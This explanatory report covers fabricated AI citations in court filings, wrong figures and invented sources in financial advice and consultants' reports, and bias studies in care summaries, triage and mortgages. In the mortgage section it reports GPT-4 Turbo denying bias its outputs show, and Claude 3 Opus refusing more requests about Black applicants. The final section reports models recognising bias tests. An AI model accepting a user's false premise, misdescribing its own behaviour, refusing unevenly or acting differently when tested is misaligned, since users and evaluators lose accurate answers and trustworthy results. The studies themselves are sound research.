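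The number of reported court cases involving false AI-generated material has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in 12 countries in about May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 by the end of that year, about 90% of them decided in 2025. The count was 979 in late January 2026 and 1,545 on 4 June, the date of the short note *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

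These figures imply that the list grew by two to three decisions a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day in 2026, with roughly the same pace before and after June. As far as the database captures it, then, the problem is large but no longer accelerating. The pace also depends on how fast Charlotin and the readers who send him cases can find them.

People without a lawyer account for most of the entries. The 50 newest decisions in the January 2026 list involved 30 people representing themselves, 18 lawyers, one prosecutor and one judge. Eighteen of the 50 led to a warning, sometimes alongside another measure. Only four led to a fine or an order to pay costs, so the large penalties that make the news are unusual.

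A decision enters the database only after someone notices the error and a court writes about it, so many errors are probably missing from it. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, a federal court in Kansas warned the plaintiff without establishing whether his brief contained any invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through a citation checker he developed and found at least two hallucinations. In the asylum case, the government's lawyers answered Sethi's brief without mentioning the two invented cases in it.

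No one knows how many court filings people write with AI, so the database can't show how often such filings contain false citations. If the number of AI-assisted briefs doubled while the share with false citations fell by a quarter, the database would still grow 50% faster. Something like this could be happening, since the share of Texas lawyers who use AI roughly doubled in two years. Courts may also have become better at spotting false citations, which would make the database grow faster too.

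A few entries may be duplicates. The January list has two entries for the same Maryland dispute on the same day, with the defendant's name spelled differently.

### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford looked up the lawyers behind 114 American decisions in the database, dated from June 2023 to early October 2025. Pfefferkorn counted 129 firms and public offices, since some cases involved more than one.

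| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–700 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government offices | 2 | 1.6% |

Lawyers in small firms have fewer colleagues to check their work and may not be able to afford the best research services. Schwartz's firm, for example, subscribed to neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis. But the table does not show that briefs from small firms are more likely to contain false citations. As Pfefferkorn notes, solo and small practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if their lawyers were no more careless than others. She also had to guess whether some of the lawyers worked alone.

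Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%. Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the AI tool. Of those, 18 involved a version of ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved LexisNexis's. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites United States v. Farris, a federal appeals decision from this year, to show that specialist research software can also produce false citations.

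In the same database download, Pfefferkorn found 160 American cases involving people who represented themselves. These cases made up 58% of the two groups combined, close to their share of the newest entries three months later.

### When nobody proves that AI was the cause

Lawyers misquoted cases long before language models existed, and courts often don't establish where an error came from. Charlotin listed the AI tool as "implied" for 42 of the 50 newest decisions in January.

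Some courts have found that lawyers used AI to draft filings. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court in the South, determined that a lawyer had used AI to draft much or all of a reply brief and had not checked it, and fined her $2,500. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge found that Rudy Renfer, then a federal prosecutor, had used generative AI to draft a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings.

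In Prososki v. Regan, the Nebraska judges did not decide whether the husband's lawyer, Greg Lake, had used AI. Lake denied it and blamed careless copying from Westlaw, a cracked laptop screen and the filing of the wrong draft. The judges said careless copying might explain a few wrong page references but not quotations that appear nowhere in Nebraska law. They nonetheless wrote that their analysis would be the same either way. Lake later admitted using AI, and the court suspended him in April 2026, according to Jimenez's post on a divorce-law website, *Nebraska Suspends Omaha Attorney for AI-Faked Citations in Divorce Appeal*.

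In the asylum case, Rounds told the judges three times at a hearing that nobody had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was "possible". He and Sethi eventually accepted that AI was the probable cause. The judges inferred its use from the errors themselves, because a typing error could not turn Udo v. Garland, which Sethi said he had meant to cite, into "Eduardo v. Garland" with a different volume and page.

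Courts can discipline a lawyer for filing a false brief without deciding whether AI wrote it. The Ninth Circuit held that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing such a brief, whoever or whatever wrote it. Cases decided this way are less useful for counting the harm done by AI, since a few of the errors in them may be human.

### What clients lost

The worst known loss to a party is in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky. Joanne Couvrette sued her two brothers for control of the family winery and sought $12 million. Over five months, her lawyers filed three briefs with 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. When the other side pointed these out, her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, removed the false material and refiled his argument without explanation. The judge called this an attempted cover-up, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers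 for AI errors*.

In December 2025 the judge struck the briefs and dismissed Couvrette's claims with prejudice, so she cannot bring them again. He fined Brigandi $15,500 under a formula from an earlier Oregon ruling, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). The formula sets $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. According to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026), the court also awarded the other side $94,704 in costs and fees, and a local lawyer who had taken little part in the case must pay 15% of that amount. The fine and the award totaled $110,204.

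The defendants said that Couvrette had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself, and neither she nor Brigandi offered evidence against this. The judge gave her suspected role as a reason for dismissing the claims, so the case is not a clear example of a client injured by her lawyer. She told a newspaper that she planned to appeal.

Jason Regan, the husband in the Nebraska case, fits the description better. He wanted more time with his child and a different division of property. The Nebraska Supreme Court struck his lawyer's brief and dismissed the appeal. "In fairness to Jason", the judges still checked for plain error, meaning a mistake so obvious and serious that leaving it would damage the fairness of the process, and found none. Regan therefore lost the chance of a full review, which might have won him something if his brief had been good, though he might have lost anyway.

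In LNU v. Blanche, the judges granted the asylum seekers' petition in November 2025, seven months before suspending both lawyers from the court for six months. Salah's client lost, but the client had failed to challenge one ground for his deportation at an earlier stage, and the judges found that his conviction for battery barred him from relief in any case. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit (2026) rejected a petition from a Colombian couple and their three children, and warned their lawyer about relying on what appeared to be a fabricated case. It is hard to know what would have happened to such families with an honest brief, because a lawyer who cites invented cases may have left out a real one that would have helped.

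### What opponents and courts paid

Opponents' losses are easier to establish because courts sometimes order the lawyer at fault to repay them. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), lawyers filed a brief in the Oregon Court of Appeals that attributed invented quotations and false legal propositions to real cases. The opponent had already answered the brief, and the court refused the lawyers' replacement because it was so different that the opponent would have had to answer again. The lawyers had to pay $8,044.25 of the opponent's legal fees, according to a notice from the Oregon courts.

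People who represent themselves can face similar bills. A Missouri court ordered one man to pay $10,000 towards the other side's fees after he cited 22 invented authorities. These awards can cover more than the time spent looking for missing cases. In Couvrette, the amount covered the defendants' work on the main motions as well as on the sanctions. Some opponents don't recover their costs, and Avianca never asked for its own.

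In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, both sides cited invented authorities. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

Courts do much of the checking themselves. In Salah's case, the judges traced the quotations, asked for an explanation, reinstated a hearing that both sides had agreed to skip, and then issued a further order to each lawyer. In *Witkins v. McGreevy* (2026), the Oregon Supreme Court ordered the petitioners to confirm every citation under penalty of perjury. Less than 12 hours after receiving the order, they filed a declaration that cited at least four more cases that do not exist, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026). The court dismissed the petition, and its chief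 justice said that time spent on fabricated arguments "comes at the expense of other cases".

### When the ruling itself is wrong

A false citation can do more damage in a ruling than in a brief, because the parties have to obey a ruling and later courts may rely on it. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors. In October, Senator Charles Grassley released the judges' replies to his questions about what had happened. Both said that staff had used AI and that the rulings had not gone through the usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

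Neals's ruling, in a lawsuit over shares of the drug company CorMedix, contained quotations that do not appear in the cited cases. A law student intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Neals told Grassley that withdrawing the decision quickly had avoided "any irreparable harm to litigants or counsel".

A law clerk for Judge Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* reported that the ruling referred to parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the case. Wingate said it was an early draft that someone had posted by mistake, before the several lawyers who normally review his opinions had seen it, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

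The parties in both cases had lawyers who read the rulings closely and objected. A person without a lawyer might assume that a judge's citations are correct and might not know how to look them up.

Courts elsewhere have had the same problem. The High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India decided Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao in January 2026. Charlotin lists a judge as the user of AI in that case and records four invented cases.

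Even people who know that a case is false can repeat it by accident. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm submitted a brief to Castel about the invented cases, and its list of legal authorities included three of them. They noticed the mistake and corrected it themselves.

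## Wrong figures and sources in financial advice and reports

Figures in financial advice go out of date much faster than citations of court cases, which stay correct for decades. A correct figure can be wrong a month later because governments change tax limits and banks change interest rates. Anyone checking a figure therefore has to confirm that its source is current and that the figure belongs to the right company and period.

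### How figures go wrong

Britain's Financial Services Compensation Scheme repays savers, up to a limit, if their bank fails. On 1 December 2025 the limit rose from £85,000 to £120,000 per person at each institution. More than three months later, the free version of ChatGPT still gave the old limit, as Jenkin reports in *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* When Jenkin, a savings writer at the British consumer organisation Which?, asked again, ChatGPT gave the same answer, and it corrected the figure only when he asked for its source.

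This mistake is probably common because years of web pages give the old figure and only a few months of pages give the new one. Searching the web doesn't always help. In Rowe's podcast *Can AI replace financial advice?*, the Which? journalist Josh Wilson says a chatbot may find a month-old savings rate and fail to detect that it has changed. The harm depends on the direction of the change. A saver who thinks the old £85,000 limit still applies might open a second account unnecessarily, but if the limit had fallen, the same mistake could leave savings unprotected.

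EY Canada, part of one of the world's four largest accounting firms, made other kinds of error in a 2025 report on fraud in loyalty schemes such as air miles. On one page it said attacks on these schemes had risen 89% since 2019, and on another it said they had risen 89% between 2018 and 2019. The original source partly supports the second version, according to *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series of investigations by GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software. A reader who saw only the first version might think that attacks had nearly doubled in recent years.

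The report also contains figures that contradict each other. EY first valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and estimated that 30% to 50% of them went unused, which would be $60 billion to $100 billion. Later it gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. If at most half of points go unused, all points together would have to be worth at least $400 billion. Ghani, an accounting manager at a telecoms company, argues that an analytical review, which tests whether figures make sense together, would have caught this. A reviewer could have done that test using only the report's own figures.

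For the second figure, EY cited a McKinsey report that does not exist. GPTZero found the same title in a blog post published six months earlier, which also valued unused points at more than $200 billion. EY or the software it used therefore probably copied the invented source from someone else. A reviewer who searched for the title might have found the blog post and taken it as confirmation.

KPMG, another of the four firms, confused two companies. It described Verbund, an Austrian electricity provider, as using AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to manage customers' energy. GPTZero found that the press release that best matches KPMG's citation is about Verbund's investment arm putting money into Qurrent, a Swedish start-up developing energy software.

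### The £25,000 question

A user can also introduce the wrong figure. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* (November 2025) reports a test of six AI tools on 40 common questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included warning people to consult a professional. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%. The scores combine all five criteria, so ChatGPT's 64% does not mean that 36% of its answers were wrong.

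One question was "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a British account in which interest and investment gains are tax-free. Savers could pay in at most £20,000 a year, and the researchers had deliberately used the wrong figure. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and advised on investing the full £25,000, according to Laughlin in *Can you trust AI?* Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. Meta AI handled this question better than ChatGPT, although it had the lowest overall score.

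A saver who followed the uncorrected advice could pay £5,000 too much into an ISA and break the rules of HMRC, the British tax authority. The direct loss would probably be small. If the extra £5,000 earned 4% interest, the basic-rate tax of 20% on a year's interest of £200 would be £40. Many savers would owe nothing, because they can earn some interest tax-free outside an ISA. A bank might refuse the excess payment, although it can't easily see what a customer has paid into an ISA elsewhere. A model that accepted a user's wrong figure could cost the user far more if the question were about a large pension contribution or the sale of a house.

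In March 2026 Jenkin asked ChatGPT where to put a lump sum of £25,000. It suggested paying £20,000 into an ISA and the rest into an ordinary savings account, which is within the ISA limit. Unlike the earlier test, Jenkin's question did not misstate the allowance as £25,000. A model may use the right figure in its own advice and still fail to correct a user who gives the wrong one.

Some answers could cost people money without containing a false statement. When the Which? researchers asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity listed the free government service alongside companies that charge high fees.

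### Tests in 2026

Which? ran a new test in 2026, putting 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools. Average accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. The tools did best on questions with stable answers that are easy to find online, such as how equity release (a way for older homeowners to raise money from their homes) works. They did worse on current rates. ChatGPT named a savings product that doesn't exist, while Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

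Some answers were correct for a different country from the one the testers were in. The testers asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without saying they were in Britain, and ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look at the past 60 to 180 days of medical history. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who relied on the shorter period might leave out an illness and later have a claim refused.

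Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said it got different results with ChatGPT's search tool switched on. Both objections are reasonable. Jenkin also got different answers when he asked ChatGPT the same question on several occasions, so a single set of answers can show that these errors happen but not how often. Wilson replies that so many people use these tools that even one bad answer in 20 could do a lot of harm. We can't tell from the two Which? tests whether the tools improved, because the questions and the marking changed. Developers have since released newer models.

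In a 2026 test, a comparison site asked Claude for the safest way for a beginner to invest in cryptocurrency. Claude wrongly described the exchange Binance as registered with the FCA, according to the news site DIGIT. Binance had to stop its regulated activities in the UK in 2021. A beginner might take registration as a sign that the exchange is safe.

### Invented sources in consultants' reports

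Since 2025, outsiders have found false or misleading sources in reports from all four of the largest accounting firms. None of the reports below was mainly about finance, but they are relevant because these firms also advise companies and governments on how to spend money.

| Report | Subject | Client and price | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia, July 2025 | Computer system behind welfare penalties | Australian government, about A$440,000 | Refund of just over A$97,000 |
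| Deloitte Canada, May 2025 | Health staffing | Newfoundland and Labrador, about C$1.6 million | Corrections; province still considering compensation in March 2026 |
| EY Canada, late 2025 | Fraud in loyalty schemes | None; the firm's own publication | Withdrawn in May 2026 |
| KPMG, October 2025 | AI and customer service | None; the firm's own publication | Withdrawn in June 2026 |
| PwC Middle East, four reports, 2024–2026 | Mostly AI and electric vehicles | None; the firm's own publications | PwC said it was updating citations |

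Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, exposed the errors in the Australian report. Paoli reported in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025; the price is in US dollars) that Rudge noticed the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) told the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

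The refund was about 22% of the contract's original value, based on figures from CFO Dive. It was the last instalment of the fee, so it doesn't measure the harm done. Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department also said the substance of the review stood. If they are right, the government lost some staff time and some reason to trust the report, but did not act on bad advice.

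The Canadian report could have done more damage, because Deloitte cited nonexistent papers to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). According to the news outlet The Independent, the firm acknowledged four false citations supporting claims about matters such as recruitment and virtual care. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a few citations. A province that chose a recruitment scheme because of an invented study could waste more than the consultant's fee, but it isn't clear whether Newfoundland and Labrador did so.

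The province's 2023 contract with Deloitte had no terms on the use of AI. The province now requires bidders to declare whether they will use AI and reserves the right to audit that use, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026).

No client paid for the EY and KPMG reports, so any loss fell on their readers and on the organisations they described. A newspaper article that cited EY's report ran in more than 60 Australian papers, and GPTZero found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity drew on the report in their answers. Constantin reported in *KPMG pulled its AI report* (2026) that the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about their use of AI.

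GPTZero judged only five of KPMG's 45 citations accurate, but its standard was harsh, counting a paraphrased title as a fault even if the page existed. Whether the sources supported KPMG's claims is a more useful test. GPTZero matched 33 of the citations to a likely source, and 14 of these sources did not support the claim. One was a Microsoft article about the telecoms company KPN, in which the "agents" were human employees. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), nobody has confirmed how much of the KPMG report AI produced.

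According to *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026), PwC cited a survey of Middle Eastern chief executives but linked to a news article that didn't mention it. Another link carried a ChatGPT tag, which suggests that someone found the page through ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT wrote the report.

GPTZero exposed the EY, KPMG and PwC errors and used its investigations to advertise its citation checker, so it gains from finding such errors. However, there is independent evidence for most of them. The Financial Times verified the errors in PwC's reports, and the organisations named in KPMG's report disputed the report's claims. *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (Consulting.ca, 2026) gives GPTZero's figures for EY. Anyone can search for the 16 of 27 references that GPTZero judged to be hallucinated, but its estimate that AI wrote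 72% of the text depends on its own detector.

### Who has lost money

In Poland, the construction firm Exdrog lost a public road maintenance contract that it had won with the lowest bid, 15.5 million zloty (€3.66 million). Rival bidders challenged the award because Exdrog had cited invented tax rulings to explain its low price, according to Notes from Poland's *Firm excluded from Polish road tender after submitting AI-generated bid* (2025). A certificate from Poland's tax information service showed that the rulings had never existed, according to *Success before the National Appeals Chamber in the AI case*, an account by Lynx Legal, the law firm on the winning side.

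The appeals chamber ordered Exdrog's exclusion from the tender. WBJ's *KIO orders Exdrog to exclude misleading AI report from tender* (2025) reports that the chamber treated the false rulings in Exdrog's 280-page explanation as an oversight rather than fraud. Exdrog lost 15.5 million zloty in revenue but much less in profit, perhaps very little given how low its bid was. An honest explanation of the price might also have failed to satisfy the chamber.

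*ChatGPT instead of an expert*, a blog post by the software vendor Forgent, describes a German company that bid in a tender after using only ChatGPT to review the documents. ChatGPT missed that the documents lacked a compulsory maximum quantity, and the company noticed only after losing, when it was too late to object. An earlier objection might have forced the buyer to correct the tender, but the company could still have lost.

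False citations don't always change the result of a case. Felicity Harber, a British landlord, appealed against a £3,265 penalty for failing to tell HMRC about a capital gains tax bill, according to LandlordZONE's *Judge slams AI following landlord's inaccurate tax bill appeal*. She relied on nine tribunal decisions that AI had invented. The judge upheld the penalty in 2023 and said that the decision would have been the same without the false cases, as the Law Gazette reported.

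British taxpayers who act on a wrong answer usually bear the cost themselves, even when the answer comes from the government's own chatbot. The chatbot draws only on official guidance and scored 90% for accuracy in its final testing. When a Which? writer asked it about tax on rent, it answered correctly but left out that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. A landlord who claimed both would underpay. HMRC could then demand the unpaid tax and add a penalty, and the landlord probably could not blame the chatbot, because it tells users to check its answers.

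Surveys suggest that financial losses from wrong AI answers are common, but the evidence is weak. In a survey published by the comparison site Uswitch in August 2026, 23% of 837 British adults who had asked AI for personal advice said that a wrong answer had caused them a real problem. Of these, 25%, or about 48 people, reported a financial loss. Uswitch estimates from this that 1.3 million Britons have lost money. The losses are self-reported, and Uswitch gives no amounts, so losing £5 counts the same as losing a pension. Uswitch also used the survey to promote its own service.

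### Why fewer cases come to light than in law

Public cases like Exdrog's seem rarer than false citations in court. The likely reasons are inferred, not taken from a study. Opponents in court have a strong motive to check each other's briefs. A financial adviser's letter has no opponent to check it, and the client may have hired the adviser because they can't judge such matters themselves. The Polish case fits this explanation, since Exdrog's rivals stood to gain a contract by finding the false rulings. The consultants' reports were public, so academics, journalists and the organisations described in them could read them.

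Complaints about financial advice are also mostly private. A bank that compensates a customer for a mistake has little reason to announce it. Complaints about a general chatbot's advice may never lead to a ruling, because its users have no formal way to seek redress. According to Which?, a recent review for the FCA discussed whether AI companies should compensate people for inaccurate advice.

Even a person who knows they have lost money may struggle to trace the loss to bad advice. They would need a record of the advice, and the government's chatbot keeps a user's conversations for only 90 days. They would also have to show that they would have acted differently without the advice.

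It is also possible that fewer errors reach clients. FINRA expects American brokers to supervise their messages to customers whether or not AI drafted them, and some firms may catch mistakes that a small law office would miss. A regulator could find out by comparing a sample of advisers' letters, including ones that nobody had complained about, with the clients' files.

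## Bias in the way people are described and advised

To show that a text is biased, researchers need to compare it with a text about someone else in the same situation, which they usually have to produce themselves. Anyone with the right source can show that a drug name or a tax limit is wrong without such a comparison.

### How a counterfactual test works

The researcher starts with a case, such as a patient's record or a loan application, and makes a copy that differs in only one personal attribute. "Mrs Smith" becomes "Mr Smith", and every "she" becomes "he". The same model then processes both versions under the same instructions, and the researcher scores each output. The score can be a severity rating, a yes or no (counted as 1 or 0), or the number of times a certain word appears. The main result is the average difference between the paired scores:

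average difference = sum of (score for version A − score for version B) ÷ number of pairs

Suppose a model rates the urgency of three cases from 0 to 10, and each case has a male and a female version. It gives the male versions 7, 5 and 8, and the female versions 6, 5 and 6. The differences are 1, 0 and 2, so the model rates the male versions one point more urgent on average.

Three pairs are weak evidence, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Careful researchers therefore also repeat identical prompts to measure how much the answers vary. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of such repeats, including 2.2% for moving patients to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. If swapping the patient's sex changed 18%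 of that agent's decisions about controlled drugs, the changes might reflect this ordinary variation rather than the patient's sex.

An average can also hide bias. If a model favoured men in half the cases and women by the same amount in the other half, the average difference would be zero.

A consistent gap beyond this noise shows that the attribute changed the output, because nothing else differs between the versions. The gap doesn't show which output was right or whether a reader would have acted on the difference, and it may not appear with other models, instructions or cases. Results are harder to interpret when researchers signal race through a name, because a name can also suggest social class.

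### Two summaries of the same person

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran this test on social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people, one for each person, all receiving care from a London local authority. Rickman used a model to swap the person's sex in each description and software to check that the two versions matched sentence by sentence. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

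Two of the four models dated from 2019, and both treated men and women somewhat differently. The other two, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024 and are small and old by today's standards. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure, while Gemma showed the largest differences of all. The table gives some of the counts from Gemma's summaries, which were based on the same facts for each sex.

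| Words in Gemma's summaries | Female versions | Male versions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The gap in health terms is modest, about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health, but some individual summaries differ enough to affect a decision. In one pair, Gemma's summary described an 84-year-old man who lived alone and had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same person was a woman, the summary gave her age, mentioned that she lived alone, and included the sentence "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

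A fact-checker could pass both summaries, because the record may well support every claim in them. A person can have poor mobility, as the first summary says, and still wash and dress without help, as the second says. But a care manager with one visit to allocate would probably give it to the man. The bias is in which true facts Gemma included, and checking each summary separately would miss it because it doesn't compare the two.

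Vague wording can have the same effect. Gemma's summary of one man's hospital stay listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's version mentioned only "health complications", which was also accurate.

Gemma's output varies from run to run, so chance could explain any one of these pairs. The counts are better evidence of a pattern, and Rickman found a similar pattern in about 400 artificial records. He also checked whether Gemma invented illnesses for men or omitted them for women. He searched all the summaries for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original record, and found only 18 invented diagnoses in about 1.6 million opportunities. The differences therefore came mainly from omissions in the women's summaries.

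Measuring only how positive the summaries sound would have been misleading, because in a system that allocates care by need, a more negative summary may get a person more help. Software that scores text this way rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, which could look like bias against men. Rickman also had to discard one such program because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records.

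Llama 3's good result may not carry over to other kinds of text. Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

### Emergency care and pain relief

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested what nine models recommended for 1,000 emergency department cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a press release from the researchers' institution, the models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones.

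The models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. A later paper, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, gives the same figure but as a comparison with other groups rather than with what was clinically indicated. Unnecessary care can also do harm. An invasive procedure can injure a patient, and someone who came in with a broken wrist may resent a psychiatric referral.

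Pain relief is a natural place to look for bias because doctors have no objective measure of pain, and their treatment of it is known to differ between groups. In one emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar. Models learn partly from text by and about such doctors. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, found that one, Qwen, suggested women needed less pain medication.

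Young and Matthews tested 17 models from several developers, including Qwen, in November 2026. The models assessed six acute-pain cases and 50 cases written by clinicians, with the patient's race and sex either stated or suggested by a name. The researchers made 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies. About 69 of these would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and no difference remained significant. Every difference in the models' pain ratings was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

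The result for opioids is weaker. In the smaller study, Young and Matthews could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between men and women in the emergency department. The few differences that remained after a correction within a single model favoured Black patients. The choice of model and settings had a much larger effect. Depending on them, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. A hospital that tested only for bias could miss this inconsistency.

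This null result covers only pain care. In an earlier study of emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that swapping a patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. Repeating a prompt can change up to about 24% of some models' answers, so noise could explain the lower figure but probably not the higher one. Another triage study they cite found that models gave harmful priorities to patients with a history of homelessness, psychiatric illness or substance use, a bias that audits varying only race and sex would miss. That study found no such effect for race.

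### Mortgage decisions

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real American mortgage applications and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The model was 8.5 percentage points less likely to approve Black applicants than otherwise identical white ones, and it suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher for them. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would reduce the chance of approval by the same amount.

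The gaps were wider for applicants with weaker credit. For a Black applicant with a score of 654 and an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years. This figure is hypothetical, and Bowen and colleagues don't expect banks to use an off-the-shelf chatbot for underwriting. They chose mortgages partly because the law on lending discrimination is strict and was probably in the models' training data. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate, the reply was that it relied on objective criteria.

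All eight models in the experiment suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the approval results varied. The larger Llama 3 model approved almost everyone, so it showed a significant gap in interest rates but not in approvals. A test that records only yes or no can miss bias in a graded result such as an interest rate. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, and it often objected to the mention of race. These refusals may have been well meant, but in a working system they would leave more Black applicants than white applicants without an answer.

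Real lenders don't usually give a model the applicant's race. When Bowen and colleagues replaced race with names that most Americans associate with Black or white people, the gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points for approval and 0.10 points for the interest rate. Naming a city with a large Black population also raised the rate slightly. Removing race from a form therefore reduces this bias but may not eliminate it.

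The gaps also shrank when the researchers added an instruction before each question. With "You should use no bias in making this decision", the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap fell by about 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 points. A check of approvals alone would have missed the remaining gap in interest rates. An instruction to comply with fair lending law worked less well, cutting the approval gap by about 70% and the interest rate gap by about 30%. These are large effects for one sentence, but the experiment tested the instructions on only one model, with race stated openly.

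### Names in newer models

In early 2025, the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reported that 15 of 16 studies of gender bias had found it. Some of this agreement may reflect a preference among researchers and journals for positive results. Haim and colleagues (2024) had already found that models gave biased advice when requests differed only in a person's name. According to Young and Matthews, names associated with Black women led to the least advantageous advice across 42 prompt templates.

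Newer models do better in at least some tests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications differed only in the names. The models rated people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction.

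The largest racial difference suggested by the hiring results was an advantage for Black applicants of about 0.05 points on the five-point scale. When candidates were ranked, being listed first had about as large an effect as any demographic trait the researchers measured. A firm that asks a model to rank candidates should therefore shuffle the list.

Models might behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all four candidates equal every time. The researchers therefore disguised other tests by mixing applications of different quality, and the models identified these as bias tests only 2% of the time. The rankings still showed no significant racial gap, so test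 recognition is a less likely explanation for the good behaviour.

For hiring, the disguised rankings were sensitive enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one found in an earlier study, but they weren't sensitive enough to do so for lending or triage. The study also used only 12 basic profiles in each field, compared with the 1,000 applications in the mortgage experiment, and it didn't ask models to set an interest rate. It is good evidence that bias based on names has become small in simple decisions, but repeating the mortgage experiment on current models would test more directly whether the mortgage gap has closed.

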